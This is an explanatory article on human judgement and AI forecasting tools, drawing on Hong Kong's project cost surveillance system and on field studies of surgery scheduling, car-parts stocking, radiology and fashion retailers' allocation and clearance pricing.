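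The manager may have good reason to object to the comparison. PolyU explains that the system needs a review because spending patterns differ by type of project and form of contract, and hospitals need their own curve. A hospital project that buys most of its expensive equipment in the final year will look slow beside other buildings even if it is on schedule. Narrower groups make fairer comparisons but contain fewer projects. About ten projects in a group of 200 lie below the 5th percentile, but only one does in a group of 20 hospitals, so a single unusual hospital could move the red line.

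The percentile doesn't show why spending is slow or how to fix it. The road may have spent only HK$80 million because the land became available late, because the contractor has done work but not yet billed for it, or because the winning bid was unusually cheap. The project would need a new schedule in the first case, some paperwork in the second, and a smaller budget in the third.

Project managers can already separate some of these causes with earned value analysis, which compares the budgeted value of completed work with the value planned by that date and with the actual cost. If the road's completed work was worth HK$240 million, late billing would likely explain the low spending. If it was worth only HK$80 million, the road would be behind schedule. In a comment on APM's article, Ian Heptinstall asked how the system compared with earned value analysis and pointed out that the graphs in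 the two published cases showed only actual cost.

### From a flag to a decision

APM describes a project with an approved estimate of HK$5.2 billion and a planned duration of three and a half years. The system gave it a red flag after one year, when 29% of the planned time had passed but the project had spent only 1% of its budget. The project team expected spending to catch up in later years. According to Agard, senior leaders would probably examine how rigorous that forecast was and whether the faster pace was feasible.

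The team might be right, because it might know something that a spending curve can't contain, such as a large equipment payment due next month. But it might be taking the inside view. In the road study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise adjusting a reference class forecast only on strong evidence that a project really is better or worse than past ones, because adjustments can bring the original bias back. A signed purchase order with a delivery date would be strong evidence, but a promise to work faster would not.

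A flag is only a recommendation to look at the project, and the reviewers choose the response. Heads of department take recovery action on amber projects, and red projects can receive more support or direct intervention from senior leaders. APM doesn't say what happens if a project team disputes a flag, or how often the senior meeting has reviewed a red project and taken no action.

The Bureau has a clearer procedure for contract changes, described in its 2025 paper for the Legislative Council, *Measures to enhance and uplift the performance of public works projects*. The Bureau's Project Strategy and Governance Office reviews changes worth HK$1.4 million or more and advises the Controlling Officer, the official responsible for the spending. The Controlling Officer then decides whether to go ahead, so it is clear who is responsible for the decision if the two disagree.

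If a contractor receives regular payments for poor work, the spending curve will look normal, so the project will stay green and get no extra review. A department that wanted to avoid the senior meeting could also bring some payments forward.

### How accurate the warnings are

The main paper on the system is *AI in Action*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022). Some of its authors had a stake in the results. Oxford Global Projects, which published the paper, developed the AI with the Bureau. By 2026 one author, Ricky Lau, was the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works), the official who chairs the senior meeting.

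APM reports that the AI accurately forecast a red-flag overspend 69% of the time, compared with 3% for flags assigned at random. This could mean that the system caught 69% of the projects that overspent badly. If 30 of 1,000 projects did so, it would have caught about 21. The top red band contains 50 of every 1,000 projects, so at least 29 of its flags would have been false alarms. The figure could instead mean that 69% of the flags were right, in which case 31% were false alarms and the number of missed overspends is unknown. APM doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate or say whether the developers tested the system on projects they hadn't used to build it.

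Serious overspending is rare in Hong Kong, which makes false alarms more likely. The Legislative Council paper reports that 15 of the 575 projects approved over ten legislative sessions, or about 3%, needed more money. *AI in action* puts the share of projects exceeding their budgets at 10%.

In a second stage, the developers trained a deep neural network to forecast final costs from a project's progress, its planned duration and the share of its approved budget spent so far. Even with only three inputs, the manager can no longer reproduce the forecast by counting past projects. APM puts the error at ±8% on "forecasted portfolio costs". The error on a single project could be much larger, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out when costs are added together. If 25 projects of equal size each had a typical error of 40%, and the errors were unrelated, the typical error on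 their combined cost would be 8%.

The network forecast a final cost of HK$5.1 billion for the project with the approved estimate of HK$5.2 billion. APM presents this as a warning because the project's budget was HK$4.0 billion, but it doesn't explain why the budget and the estimate differ. The forecast is more than a quarter above the budget and slightly below the estimate, so a reviewer would need to know which figure to use before deciding whether the project was in trouble.

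*AI in action* describes the automated system as matching the best human cost estimates. If so, its main advantage may be that it can monitor hundreds of projects cheaply. The published accuracy figures don't show whether officials make better decisions with its warnings.

### The savings claims

Officials credit the Project Strategy and Governance Office with helping to save about HK$190 billion on more than 540 projects over nine years, according to the government news service's *Project cost-effectiveness discussed* (2025). The office began work under another name in 2016, two years before the surveillance system came into use.

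The way the Bureau calculates the saving is a stronger reason than the dates to doubt that the system produced it. The Development Bureau's *LCQ21*, a written reply to a legislator in July 2025, compares the HK$190 billion saving with the roughly HK$1,200 billion originally estimated by the policy bureaux proposing the projects, a reduction of about 16%. The office looks for savings by questioning designs, construction methods and costs before the legislature approves the money. In a separate reply, the Development Bureau reports cutting HK$31.6 billion from HK$228 billion of estimates for 63 projects that needed funding approval. The surveillance system monitors projects after approval, so it cannot have contributed much to savings of this kind.

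Some of these savings may also exist only on paper. A policy bureau that expects a cut might ask for HK$120 million for a building it could deliver for HK$100 million. Reducing the estimate to HK$100 million would then count as a HK$20 million saving, although the building would have cost HK$100 million anyway.

APM links savings to the AI tools more directly. It reports that since their introduction the Bureau has "optimized" budget allocations by 10%, saving nearly €1.5 billion a year across more than 500 projects. But Hong Kong's projects already tended to finish well under budget. If a project would cost HK$850 million either way, cutting its budget from HK$1 billion to HK$900 million doesn't reduce its cost, though it does free HK$100 million for other work, which is useful to a government with a long list of projects.

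Comparing costs before and after October 2018 wouldn't isolate the system's effect, because other practices changed too. In September 2020, the government began inviting tenders before applying for funding, so that estimates could reflect the prices contractors offered. More projects also adopted a collaborative form of contract. In *Follow-up action to meeting on 13 May 2025* (2025), the Development Bureau cites a University of Hong Kong study that found construction periods about 10% shorter under these contracts.

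A better comparison would be between projects just above and just below the threshold for a flag. Projects at the 69th and 71st percentiles have nearly the same spending pattern, but only those at the 71st get an amber flag and a review by the head of department. If the reviews help, projects just above the threshold should finish closer to their budgets and schedules than those just below it. The Bureau could check its records for this difference if it has kept the percentiles and flags. Few projects fall close to the thresholds for a red flag, so measuring the effect of the senior meeting would take longer. The Bureau could also run a trial that randomly selects which borderline projects go to the meeting.

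### New requirements for AI in 2026

PolyU's review of the system includes support for developing its AI forecasts. In May 2025, the Bureau told the Legislative Council that it was working with Oxford Global Projects to predict overruns from the early spending of new projects, using data from more than 800 projects completed over 20 years.

The Development Bureau's latest AI policy covers other tasks. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* (2026), a circular of 4 March 2026, requires AI in consultancies worth more than HK$15 million and works contracts worth more than HK$30 million, starting with those the Bureau puts out from 1 June. A senior officer can exempt a project on exceptional grounds. The circular doesn't mention the surveillance system. The accompanying *Inventory of Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology in Capital Works Projects* (2026) lists three uses: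 designing foundations and retaining structures, checking tender documents, and retrieving information from site records. For the design work, simpler automation also qualifies.

The client must review a contractor's AI proposal before accepting it, but this review covers the planned tool, not each output. For individual outputs, the inventory requires design software to explain any breach of standards that it finds. The document checker and the retrieval tool must link to their sources so that users can verify the results, much as they can examine the past projects behind a percentile. The links are less helpful when the software fails to notice that a clause is missing from a tender, because the user gets no warning and has no link to follow.

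Contractors and consultants must also report on how they used the AI. For tender documents, the client receives a summary to check. For designs, the report must show how much time the software saved and how much more of the structure's permitted capacity the design uses. Neither the circular nor the inventory requires a record of AI outputs that engineers rejected or errors they discovered later. Without these records, the Bureau can count the hours saved but will have little evidence of whether human checking catches the AI's mistakes.

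## When the manager knows something the model does not: surgery schedules and car-parts stock

The Hong Kong project team that expected its spending to catch up may have known about a payment that no spending curve could include. Private information like this is the main argument for letting managers override AI recommendations. Suppose an AI system forecasts that an operation will take 95 minutes, based on a hospital database that doesn't record scarring. The surgeon remembers heavy scarring from the patient's previous operation and books 140 minutes instead.

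Overrides like this improve the hospital's schedule only if surgeons know relevant facts that are missing from the system's data, recognise which operations those facts affect, and leave the other forecasts alone. They must also change the forecast by roughly the right amount. If the operation takes 140 minutes, booking 200 is a bigger error than accepting the forecast of 95.

### Planning how long an operation will take

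Planning an operation is much like scheduling a small project. Someone who knows the case in detail estimates how long it will take, other people plan around the estimate, and a late finish means overtime and delays for whoever comes next. The estimates also tend to be optimistic. Kwong, Noorchenarboo and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Predict How Long a Surgery Will Take*, used records of 17,246 operations at three hospitals and found that surgeons' estimates were on average more than 18 minutes too short. Their best model, a neural network, had almost no average bias but still missed the true duration by 31.8 minutes on average.

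A hospital could remove the surgeons' average bias without AI by adding 18 minutes to every estimate. Private information could help with the remaining errors because they differ from one operation to the next.

The comparison with projects has limits. A hospital may perform the same procedure hundreds of times a year and learns each duration the same day, whereas a construction firm may wait years for the results of a few comparable projects. A project also depends on permits, suppliers and weather over many months, so its manager probably has more private information than a surgeon, but fewer chances to learn whether it was useful. A project manager can often add workers to finish sooner, while a surgeon has less scope to speed up an operation.

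*Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration Under Information Asymmetry* reports an experiment in which healthcare professionals planned surgery durations with AI forecasts. In a 2×2 design, participants received the forecast either alone or with an explanation. The researchers tested each format when the professional and the AI system had the same information and when the professional had information that the system lacked.

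Participants sensibly trusted the system less when it lacked information they had. Explanations significantly increased trust in both situations, but the extra trust did not consistently lead to more accurate forecasts.

One possible reason is that an explanation can affect surgeons in opposite ways. A surgeon who reads that the 95-minute forecast is based on the procedure and the patient's age might notice that scarring is missing and add time. Another might find those reasons sensible and move their estimate closer to 95 minutes. In the second case, the explanation increases trust but makes the schedule worse.

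### New parts and old parts

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested the value of managers' knowledge at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool recommended removing certain parts from certain stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes these merchants as corporate buyers. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. Each product was in both groups, so differences between products can't explain the results.

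The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced profits on mature and declining products. For a given product in a given store, the gain on growing products was roughly two to four times the loss on the others. The overrides still reduced profits overall because growing products were a small part of the total.

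The manager's private information is probably greatest for new products, because the tool has little sales history to use. Suppose a water pump sold four units in its first year, and the tool recommends removing it. The buyer may know that the car it fits is about to reach the age at which water pumps fail, and expect to sell 15 next year. For a pump that has been on sale for ten years, the sales record already reflects most of what the buyer knows, so an override is more likely to introduce a mistake than to add information. Fashion retailers have to make decisions about new products with little sales history every season.

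*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele, 2025) reports a better overall result from a later experiment at a spare-parts chain. Here the merchants could change the demand forecast, which an algorithm then used to work out how much to stock. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with no human intervention.

This arrangement may suit managers better. A buyer who knows that demand for a pump will rise can enter the higher demand and let the algorithm weigh the cost of unsold pumps against the cost of lost sales. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways. The earlier one covered only products the tool recommended removing, so comparing them doesn't prove that changing an input works better than overriding a decision.

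New products again gained the most. In their web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele classify only 521 of the 17,476 products as growing. For these, letting merchants adjust the forecasts reduced the average squared error from 5.98 to 2.35, while the error for established products stayed at about 2.25.

### Choosing which forecasts to change

The same merchants were much worse at choosing which forecasts to change. They changed the forecasts for 82% of established high-margin products and 79% of established low-margin products. The changes increased profits on the high-margin products and had no detectable effect on the others.

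Kesavan and colleagues also ranked the products by their gross margin in the previous year and divided them into ten equal groups. Adjustments increased profits in the top three groups, reduced them in three of the lower groups, and made no clear difference in the other four. The researchers estimated that reviewing only the top three groups would have produced about 107% of the gain from reviewing everything, with 70% fewer products to review. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because they picked the best groups after seeing the results. A firm could check it by applying the same cut-off the following year. Since the firm already knows each product's margin, it would not need its merchants to choose which products to review.

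Some evidence suggests that managers choose well when to override a model, even without such a rule. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study in which managers were more likely to override a parts-stocking model when demand was volatile, and improved the stocking decisions in those cases. But the odds of an override were only 5.71% higher for volatile parts. If managers overrode 20% of recommendations for stable parts, they would override about 21% for volatile ones.

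Some overrides are not based on private information. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at a large retailer where managers improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when influenced by pressure from stakeholders or badly designed incentives. A buyer might keep a slow-selling part because its supplier complained, or because the buyer's bonus depends on never running out of stock. In the firm's records, these overrides look the same as one based on knowledge of a new car model, unless the buyer has to give a reason that someone can later check.

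*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, reports a more discouraging result for judges who decided on bail with an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than random. Bail is very different from stock control, but in both, the case for discretion is that the person may know something the algorithm's data don't include.

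Whether a manager intervenes can also depend on what the firm calls its software. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. The studies examined how users' adjustments varied with the type of system and with whether its performance was poor or improving.

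McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report in their journal article that the label "AI" had no significant effect by itself in the laboratory. But people made larger adjustments in response to poor performance by an AI system than by a traditional model. Planners in the field data showed the same stronger reaction, and they also made larger adjustments to the AI's forecasts overall. The field result is weaker evidence about the label, because the retailer changed the forecasting method and its name at the same time.

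Planners responded to real evidence about the system by lowering forecasts that were too high, raising those that were too low, and making smaller adjustments as the system improved. But the AI label gives a planner no information about next week's demand. If two systems have both been forecasting 20% too high, the planner has the same reason to correct each. Aloysius attributes the stronger reaction to disappointment, because people expect more of AI.

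Aloysius advises planners to adjust a forecast only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't cover, such as a supplier's strike, bad weather or a competitor's supply problems. This would rule out adjustments made only out of annoyance with last month's forecast, as well as routine corrections of a known bias, which the firm could build into the software.

### Changing the forecast by the right amount

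A manager with real private information can still make forecasts worse. Suppose an algorithm's forecast for each product is always wrong by ten units, too high half the time and too low the other half. A manager guesses the direction of each error and is right 60% of the time. If the manager moves every forecast ten units in the guessed direction, 60% become perfect, but the other 40% are wrong by 20. The average squared error increases from 100 to 160.

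The table shows the average squared error for adjustments of different sizes, and for a better-informed manager whose hunches are right 80% of the time.

| Size of adjustment | Right 60% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 |
| 2 units | 96 | 80 |
| 6 units | 112 | 64 |
| 10 units | 160 | 80 |

The manager who is right 60% of the time should move the forecast by only two units, and the one who is right 80% of the time should move it by six. Both would do worse if they moved it by the full amount their hunches suggest.

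Kesavan and colleagues give the general condition. If *e* is the algorithm's error and *h* is the manager's adjustment, the variance of the error after the adjustment is

var(*e*) + var(*h*) + 2 cov(*e*, *h*)

Managers' adjustments add variance of their own, var(*h*). They reduce the total variance only if they tend to go against the algorithm's errors, which makes the covariance between the two negative, and if that covariance is larger in size than half of var(*h*). At the spare-parts chain, the merchants' adjustments added 2,361 to the variance. The covariance was −2,065, which counts twice, so the total fell by about 1,768. The variance the merchants added offset more than half of the benefit from countering the algorithm's errors.

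The formula also separates the effect of private information from the effect of correcting a constant bias. A surgeon who adds 18 minutes to every estimate makes the forecasts more accurate without knowing anything about a particular patient. The merchants' average adjustment was only 0.32, so almost all of their improvement came from varying their adjustments from one forecast to the next.

### Counting the same evidence twice

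Managers also need to know how much of their information is already in the AI's forecast. Suppose one project in ten runs late. A manager reads a worrying new progress report on one project and puts its chance of delay at 40%. An AI system that uses the same report puts it at 30%.

A manager who treats the two estimates as independent will count them as two separate warnings, because both are well above the usual 10%. The calculation uses odds, the probability of delay divided by the probability of no delay. The AI's 30% is odds of 3 to 7, which is 3.86 times the usual odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the manager's own odds of 2 to 3 by 3.86 gives odds of about 2.57 to 1, or a 72% chance of delay.

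That would be correct if the AI had used separate evidence, such as late payments to suppliers. But both warnings come from the same progress report, so the manager has counted it twice. The AI's lower estimate from that report is, if anything, a reason to go below 40%.

The best evidence that experts make this mistake comes from medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also received the patient's clinical history, an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

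The radiologists did have useful private information. Access to the clinical history reduced their average deviation from the specialists by 4%. Part of this reduction may be due to the measure, since the specialists had the history too. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of the AI's and the radiologists' estimates would have scored 0.88.

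Seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them and its estimates moved their assessments 18% closer to the AI's. The estimates helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources, using the formula

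log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

In the project example, the strength of the AI's evidence is 3.86 if the manager treats it as independent. Someone who combined the sources correctly would first remove from the AI's evidence whatever their own judgement already reflected, then give both sources full weight (*b* and *d* both equal to 1). The model that best fitted the radiologists did not include that first step, which means they were double counting. Its weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence (*b*) and 0.88 for their own (*d*), so they also gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own view.

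A project manager who used the radiologists' weights would estimate about 50% whether the manager and the AI shared a progress report or had separate evidence. With a shared report, 50% is too high, because the manager started at 40% and the AI's estimate was even lower. With separate evidence, it is far too low, because the right answer is 72%.

Telling people what information the AI used may not stop them from double counting it. Fügener and Schiffels (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Surgery Planning*, proposed testing this with physicians at a German university hospital, because the physicians could then work out what to add. But Agarwal and colleagues had already told their radiologists that the algorithm used only the X-ray. The radiologists also saw 50 example cases with the AI's output and had to answer comprehension questions before they started, yet they still double counted.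 A manager may therefore treat a forecast as a second opinion even when a feature attribution lists "progress report" as an input.

The firm could change the AI instead. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Moehring's suggestion that a slightly less accurate system may help a team more if it is trained on information the human doesn't already have. A construction firm might get more from a model trained on suppliers' payment records than from a more accurate one trained on the progress reports its managers already read.

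It could also stop asking people to combine the estimates. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to both together. They also found that many more cases would suit the combination if radiologists weighed the evidence correctly, so training could change how cases should be divided. In *Division of labor between humans and algorithms in healthcare*, Walzner, Poreschack and colleagues (2023) explored assigning some surgery duration predictions to the AI, some to people and some to both. Using data from a university hospital, they found that people could do less of the work while the predictions remained accurate.

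### Confidence in one's own judgement

Managers who decide which cases to hand over to the tool need to judge their own ability accurately. A buyer who wrongly believes that their forecasts for old parts are better than the tool's will keep making those forecasts instead of handing them over.

Explanations can help experts decide when to delegate to an AI system. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which experts with a financial incentive to do well made a series of predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received a global explanation of how the AI made its predictions judged their own ability more accurately, so they delegated more often and more effectively.

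The effects occurred mainly when the explanation showed participants that the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. The benefit therefore came from what people learned about themselves, so an experiment that measured only trust in the AI would have missed it.

The working-paper version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* mentions the risk that people may lose confidence even when they are performing well. This matters when a manager has private information, because that manager will often reason differently from the AI. For example, a parts buyer who thinks mainly about which cars are reaching the age for repairs might learn that the tool relies mostly on past sales. That difference may well be a sign that the buyer should delegate the forecast for a ten-year-old part, but it may be the reason the buyer's forecast is better for a new one. The buyer would see the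 same difference in both cases, so they would also need to see how their past forecasts compared with the tool's, separately for new and old parts.

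## Fashion retailers: stock allocation and clearance prices

Researchers studied two fashion companies where employees could accept or reject an algorithm's recommendations. At Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, employees accepted more recommendations from the one of two models that they understood less. At Zara, managers accepted more recommendations after the company made its measure of revenue easier to interpret.

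### Two models for sending stock to stores

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) names the company and describes the two models.

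The interpretable model took a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. In an invented example, a store sold two, three and then ten units of a handbag, and the model gives these weeks weights of one sixth, one third and one half. Its forecast is just over six bags. Any allocator could do this sum and see that most of the forecast comes from last week's sales. If a promotion caused those ten sales and has now ended, the allocator has a good reason to send fewer bags.

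The other model used machine learning to find patterns in 16 weeks of sales and in information such as promotions and holidays. It might forecast four bags for the same store, and the allocator would have no practical way to work out why. Allocators received the simple model's recommendations for half of their decisions and the machine learning model's for the other half. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

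DeStefano and colleagues describe the two models as performing similarly. When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the machine learning model and got better results with it. According to Brown, overruling the simple model led to more frequent stockouts, fewer units sold and lower revenue.

Two models with the same average error can make errors on different products. A three-week average probably makes its worst errors just after a promotion, when an allocator can easily spot them, so some of the extra rejections may have been correct. But since the overrides did harm overall, the allocators must also have rejected many good recommendations.

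### Overconfident troubleshooting and respected peers

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: two developers, two managers and ten decision makers. They concluded that allocators engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting", rejecting an interpretable model's recommendations because they overestimated their own understanding of how the process worked. Allocators often made up a story connecting the model's inputs to its output, then overruled the output because of that story.

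For example, the simple model recommends sending eight raincoats to a store in Boston. The allocator sees that sales jumped last week, remembers that it rained, decides the jump won't last, and sends four. This may be right, but the allocator hasn't checked whether the coat also sold well in cities that stayed dry. The rain explanation feels the same to the allocator as private information. The machine learning model gives an allocator much less information from which to build such an explanation.

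The second mechanism was the influence of peers. Allocators knew that respected peers had helped develop and test the machine learning model. When allocators were unsure about demand, they could rely on the opinion of people with the same knowledge and experience. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". They believe allocators accepted more of the model's recommendations because peers had been involved and because allocators could not scrutinize its reasoning.

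This makes it hard to say how much the lack of interpretability mattered. The machine learning model was harder to understand, but it also used more data and colleagues backed it. If those colleagues had helped to build the three-week average instead, allocators might have accepted more of its recommendations. To separate the effect of interpretability from that of peer involvement, a firm would need to test both kinds of model with and without peers involved. Interviews with ten decision makers can suggest an answer but can't replace that test. If only a few allocators took part, the test would be less informative than its number of decisions implies, because one sceptical person can reject hundreds of recommendations.

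Allocators might also have rejected the simple model because it seemed too crude. *The risk of algorithm transparency* reports laboratory experiments in which participants received identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and in how much of their workings participants could see. Participants used the advice much less when they thought the algorithm was too simple for the task, but thinking it too complex had no significant effect. An allocator who learns that the tool averages three weeks of sales and ignores Christmas could lose faith in it without being overconfident. If this happened at Tapestry, the company could have shown allocators how a more sophisticated model worked without reducing acceptance.

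Li, Li and colleagues (2024) offer another account. In their theory, a person and an AI system may disagree because the system has detected something the person missed, or because they interpret the same facts differently. People are easier to persuade in the first case, according to the theory, and the system's interpretability affects which reason they assume. An allocator who knows that the raincoat forecast is an average of three weeks' sales also knows that it contains no new discovery. If the machine learning model recommends eight raincoats, the allocator may suppose that it has found a pattern, but cannot check.

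The allocators' trust led to good results because the machine learning model was good. If a faulty data feed had counted every order twice, allocators with the same trust in the model would have sent too much stock to every store. An interpretable model wouldn't necessarily have helped them catch the error. According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's summary of the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, greater transparency made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

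### Zara's old rule for clearance prices

Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. In each country one manager, supported by a small committee, decides every week which prices to cut. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines what these managers did with a tool that forecasts demand and recommends prices to maximize revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the tool increased clearance revenue by 5.8%.

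Managers' incentive pay rose with the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without being forced. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the tool but could override its recommendations. Franchise companies, which ran all the stores in other countries, could ignore the tool. The table shows what managers did in the winter 2010 sale.

| Type of country | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
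|---|---|---|---|
| Zara's own stores (34 countries) | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchises (22 countries) | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

Before they had the tool, managers relied on a rule of thumb. They divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales to find how many weeks it would last, and cut the price if it would last beyond the end of the sale. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

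Suppose a country has 100 jumpers priced at €20, sells ten a week, and has six weeks of the sale left. The stock would last ten weeks, so the old rule requires a price cut. At €12, the country would sell 96 jumpers, meeting the 90% aim, and take €1,152. At €20, it would sell only 60 but take €1,200. The tool would recommend leaving the price alone, and the manager would have to accept 40 unsold jumpers. Such disagreements were common in 2010. The tool recommended a median price cut of zero, while managers chose a median cut of 19.9%.

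Managers also cut prices to reduce their workload. Under Zara's rules, once two price categories of similar products reached the same price, they had to be priced together for the rest of the sale. A manager who cut the €19.95 tops to match those at €14.95 would therefore have one price to set each week instead of two. At the start of the winter 2010 sale, the 20 product groups in the data had more than 200 price categories. The pilot had shown that merging categories too quickly reduced revenue.

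Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found signs of both habits in the overrides. Each extra week the stock would last increased the chance of an override by about one percentage point in both types of country. Each extra price category in a product group increased it by 2.6 points in countries with Zara's own stores but reduced it by 1.5 points in franchises. The researchers suggest that franchise managers relied more on the tool when they had more prices to set. Managers of own-store countries worked together at Zara's headquarters in Spain and may have felt they had to prove themselves.

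The tool's design probably encouraged managers to keep using the old rule. UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* explains that the developers modelled the screen on the old weekly reports, which emphasised stock levels and the date stock would run out. Managers could also see a revenue forecast, which the tool recalculated if they changed the price. But unsold jumpers are easier to picture than a forecast of €48 in extra revenue.

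The researchers interpret the overrides as status quo bias, a preference for the familiar way of doing things. They write that the cause was not a mismatch between the tool's goal and the managers' costs or incentives. The pay scheme supports their claim about incentives, but a franchise company that has to store or ship unsold clothes might still have good reason to clear them.

### A revenue figure and a benchmark

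Zara made two changes to the screen to draw managers' attention to revenue. In the summer 2011 sale, it added a measure called Y, the revenue from the sale so far as a percentage of the initial stock's value at regular prices. If the 100 jumpers originally cost €30 each, keeping the price at €20 would give €1,200 out of €3,000, or a Y of 40. Cutting it to €12 would give a Y of 38.4.

Adding Y had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations. A manager who sees a Y of 40 may not know whether that is good, so in summer 2012 Zara added the manager's own Y from the same week of the previous year. If last year's figure was 36, the manager can tell that this year's sale is going better. After this change, adherence in franchises rose by about 9.5 percentage points from the 46.4% baseline.

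To estimate this effect, the researchers subtracted the change in own-store countries from the change in franchises. For example, if adherence had risen by 12 points in franchises and 2.5 points in own-store countries, the estimate would be 9.5 points. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new benchmark. Zara gave the benchmark to every country at once, so there was no comparison group without it.

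The researchers point out that the estimate is too low if own-store managers, who had helped to design the changes, also responded to them. It could also be too high, because franchises started with lower adherence and might have caught up anyway as they got used to the tool. The researchers partly addressed this by adjusting for the number of sales in which each country had used the tool.

They also considered whether the change simply reminded franchise managers that the tool existed. They rejected this explanation because the first change should have had the same effect. The argument is reasonable, but by 2012 managers had been looking at Y for a year, so the study can't show whether the benchmark would have worked without that year of practice.

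IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* quotes the researchers as finding the greatest improvement among managers who had overridden the tool most. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least, but fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some movement of this kind would happen even if Zara had changed nothing, because managers with unusually low or high adherence in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

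### From adherence to revenue

Zara wanted higher adherence because it expected that to raise revenue. Y improved overall between the winter sales of 2010 and 2013, and adherence rose too. But the clothes also changed, and the number of countries in the data grew from 56 to 84. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca don't estimate how much of the improvement came from the new screen.

A rough calculation suggests the effect was small. If the pilot's 5.8% gain required managers to follow every recommendation, and the gain grows in proportion to adherence, another 9.5 points of adherence would be worth about 0.6% of clearance revenue. The true figure could be higher if the benchmark stopped the most expensive overrides, or lower if it stopped some good ones.

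IESE Insight also reports that managers who overrode the tool more often earned less revenue. Slow sales could explain both the overrides and the lower revenue. When clothes sell slowly, the stock lasts longer, so managers are more likely to override the tool, and revenue is low whatever price they choose. The pilot is better evidence that the tool's prices beat the old rule on average, but it can't show which overrides were mistakes.

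The adherence rate also includes cases in which the recommendation made no difference. A manager who had already decided to keep the jumpers at €20 counts as following the tool if it recommends €20. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish this manager from one the tool persuaded.

An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency shows the danger of judging an algorithm by whether staff follow it. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts case lists drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. Analysts completed a smaller share of cases on time with the algorithm's lists than with the managers', by five percentage points. Suggested completion dates, assigned at random to individual cases, raised the share completed on time by about four points. Had the agency measured only how closely staff kept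 to the algorithm's lists, it could have mistaken the worse arrangement for a success.

Zara could measure the value of its managers' overrides more directly with a trial like the one on car parts, in which the company followed the tool in randomly chosen stores. Since Zara sets one price for a whole country, it would have to choose product groups at random instead. It could then compare revenue from groups priced by the tool with revenue from those where managers had the final say.

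### Showing how a model works or showing results

The two results are compatible because the companies showed their staff different things. Allocators at Tapestry could see how the simple model reached its answer, so they could dispute its reasoning. Zara's benchmark showed managers what they were supposed to maximise and how well they were doing, which gave them a reason to question their own rule. It did not show how the tool calculated a price.

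Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared explaining an AI system's predictions with showing people the actual results, within the same experiments. About 1,500 people recruited online estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw the system's prediction and could revise their own. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the system's predictions, some learned after each case what the couple had decided, and others received both or neither.

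Learning the results moved people about 0.3 standard deviations further towards the AI's predictions than receiving no feedback did. The charts' effect was between a third and half as large, and it wasn't reliable across the two experiments. Neither kind of information improved participants' accuracy much, even though the AI was more accurate than they were on average.

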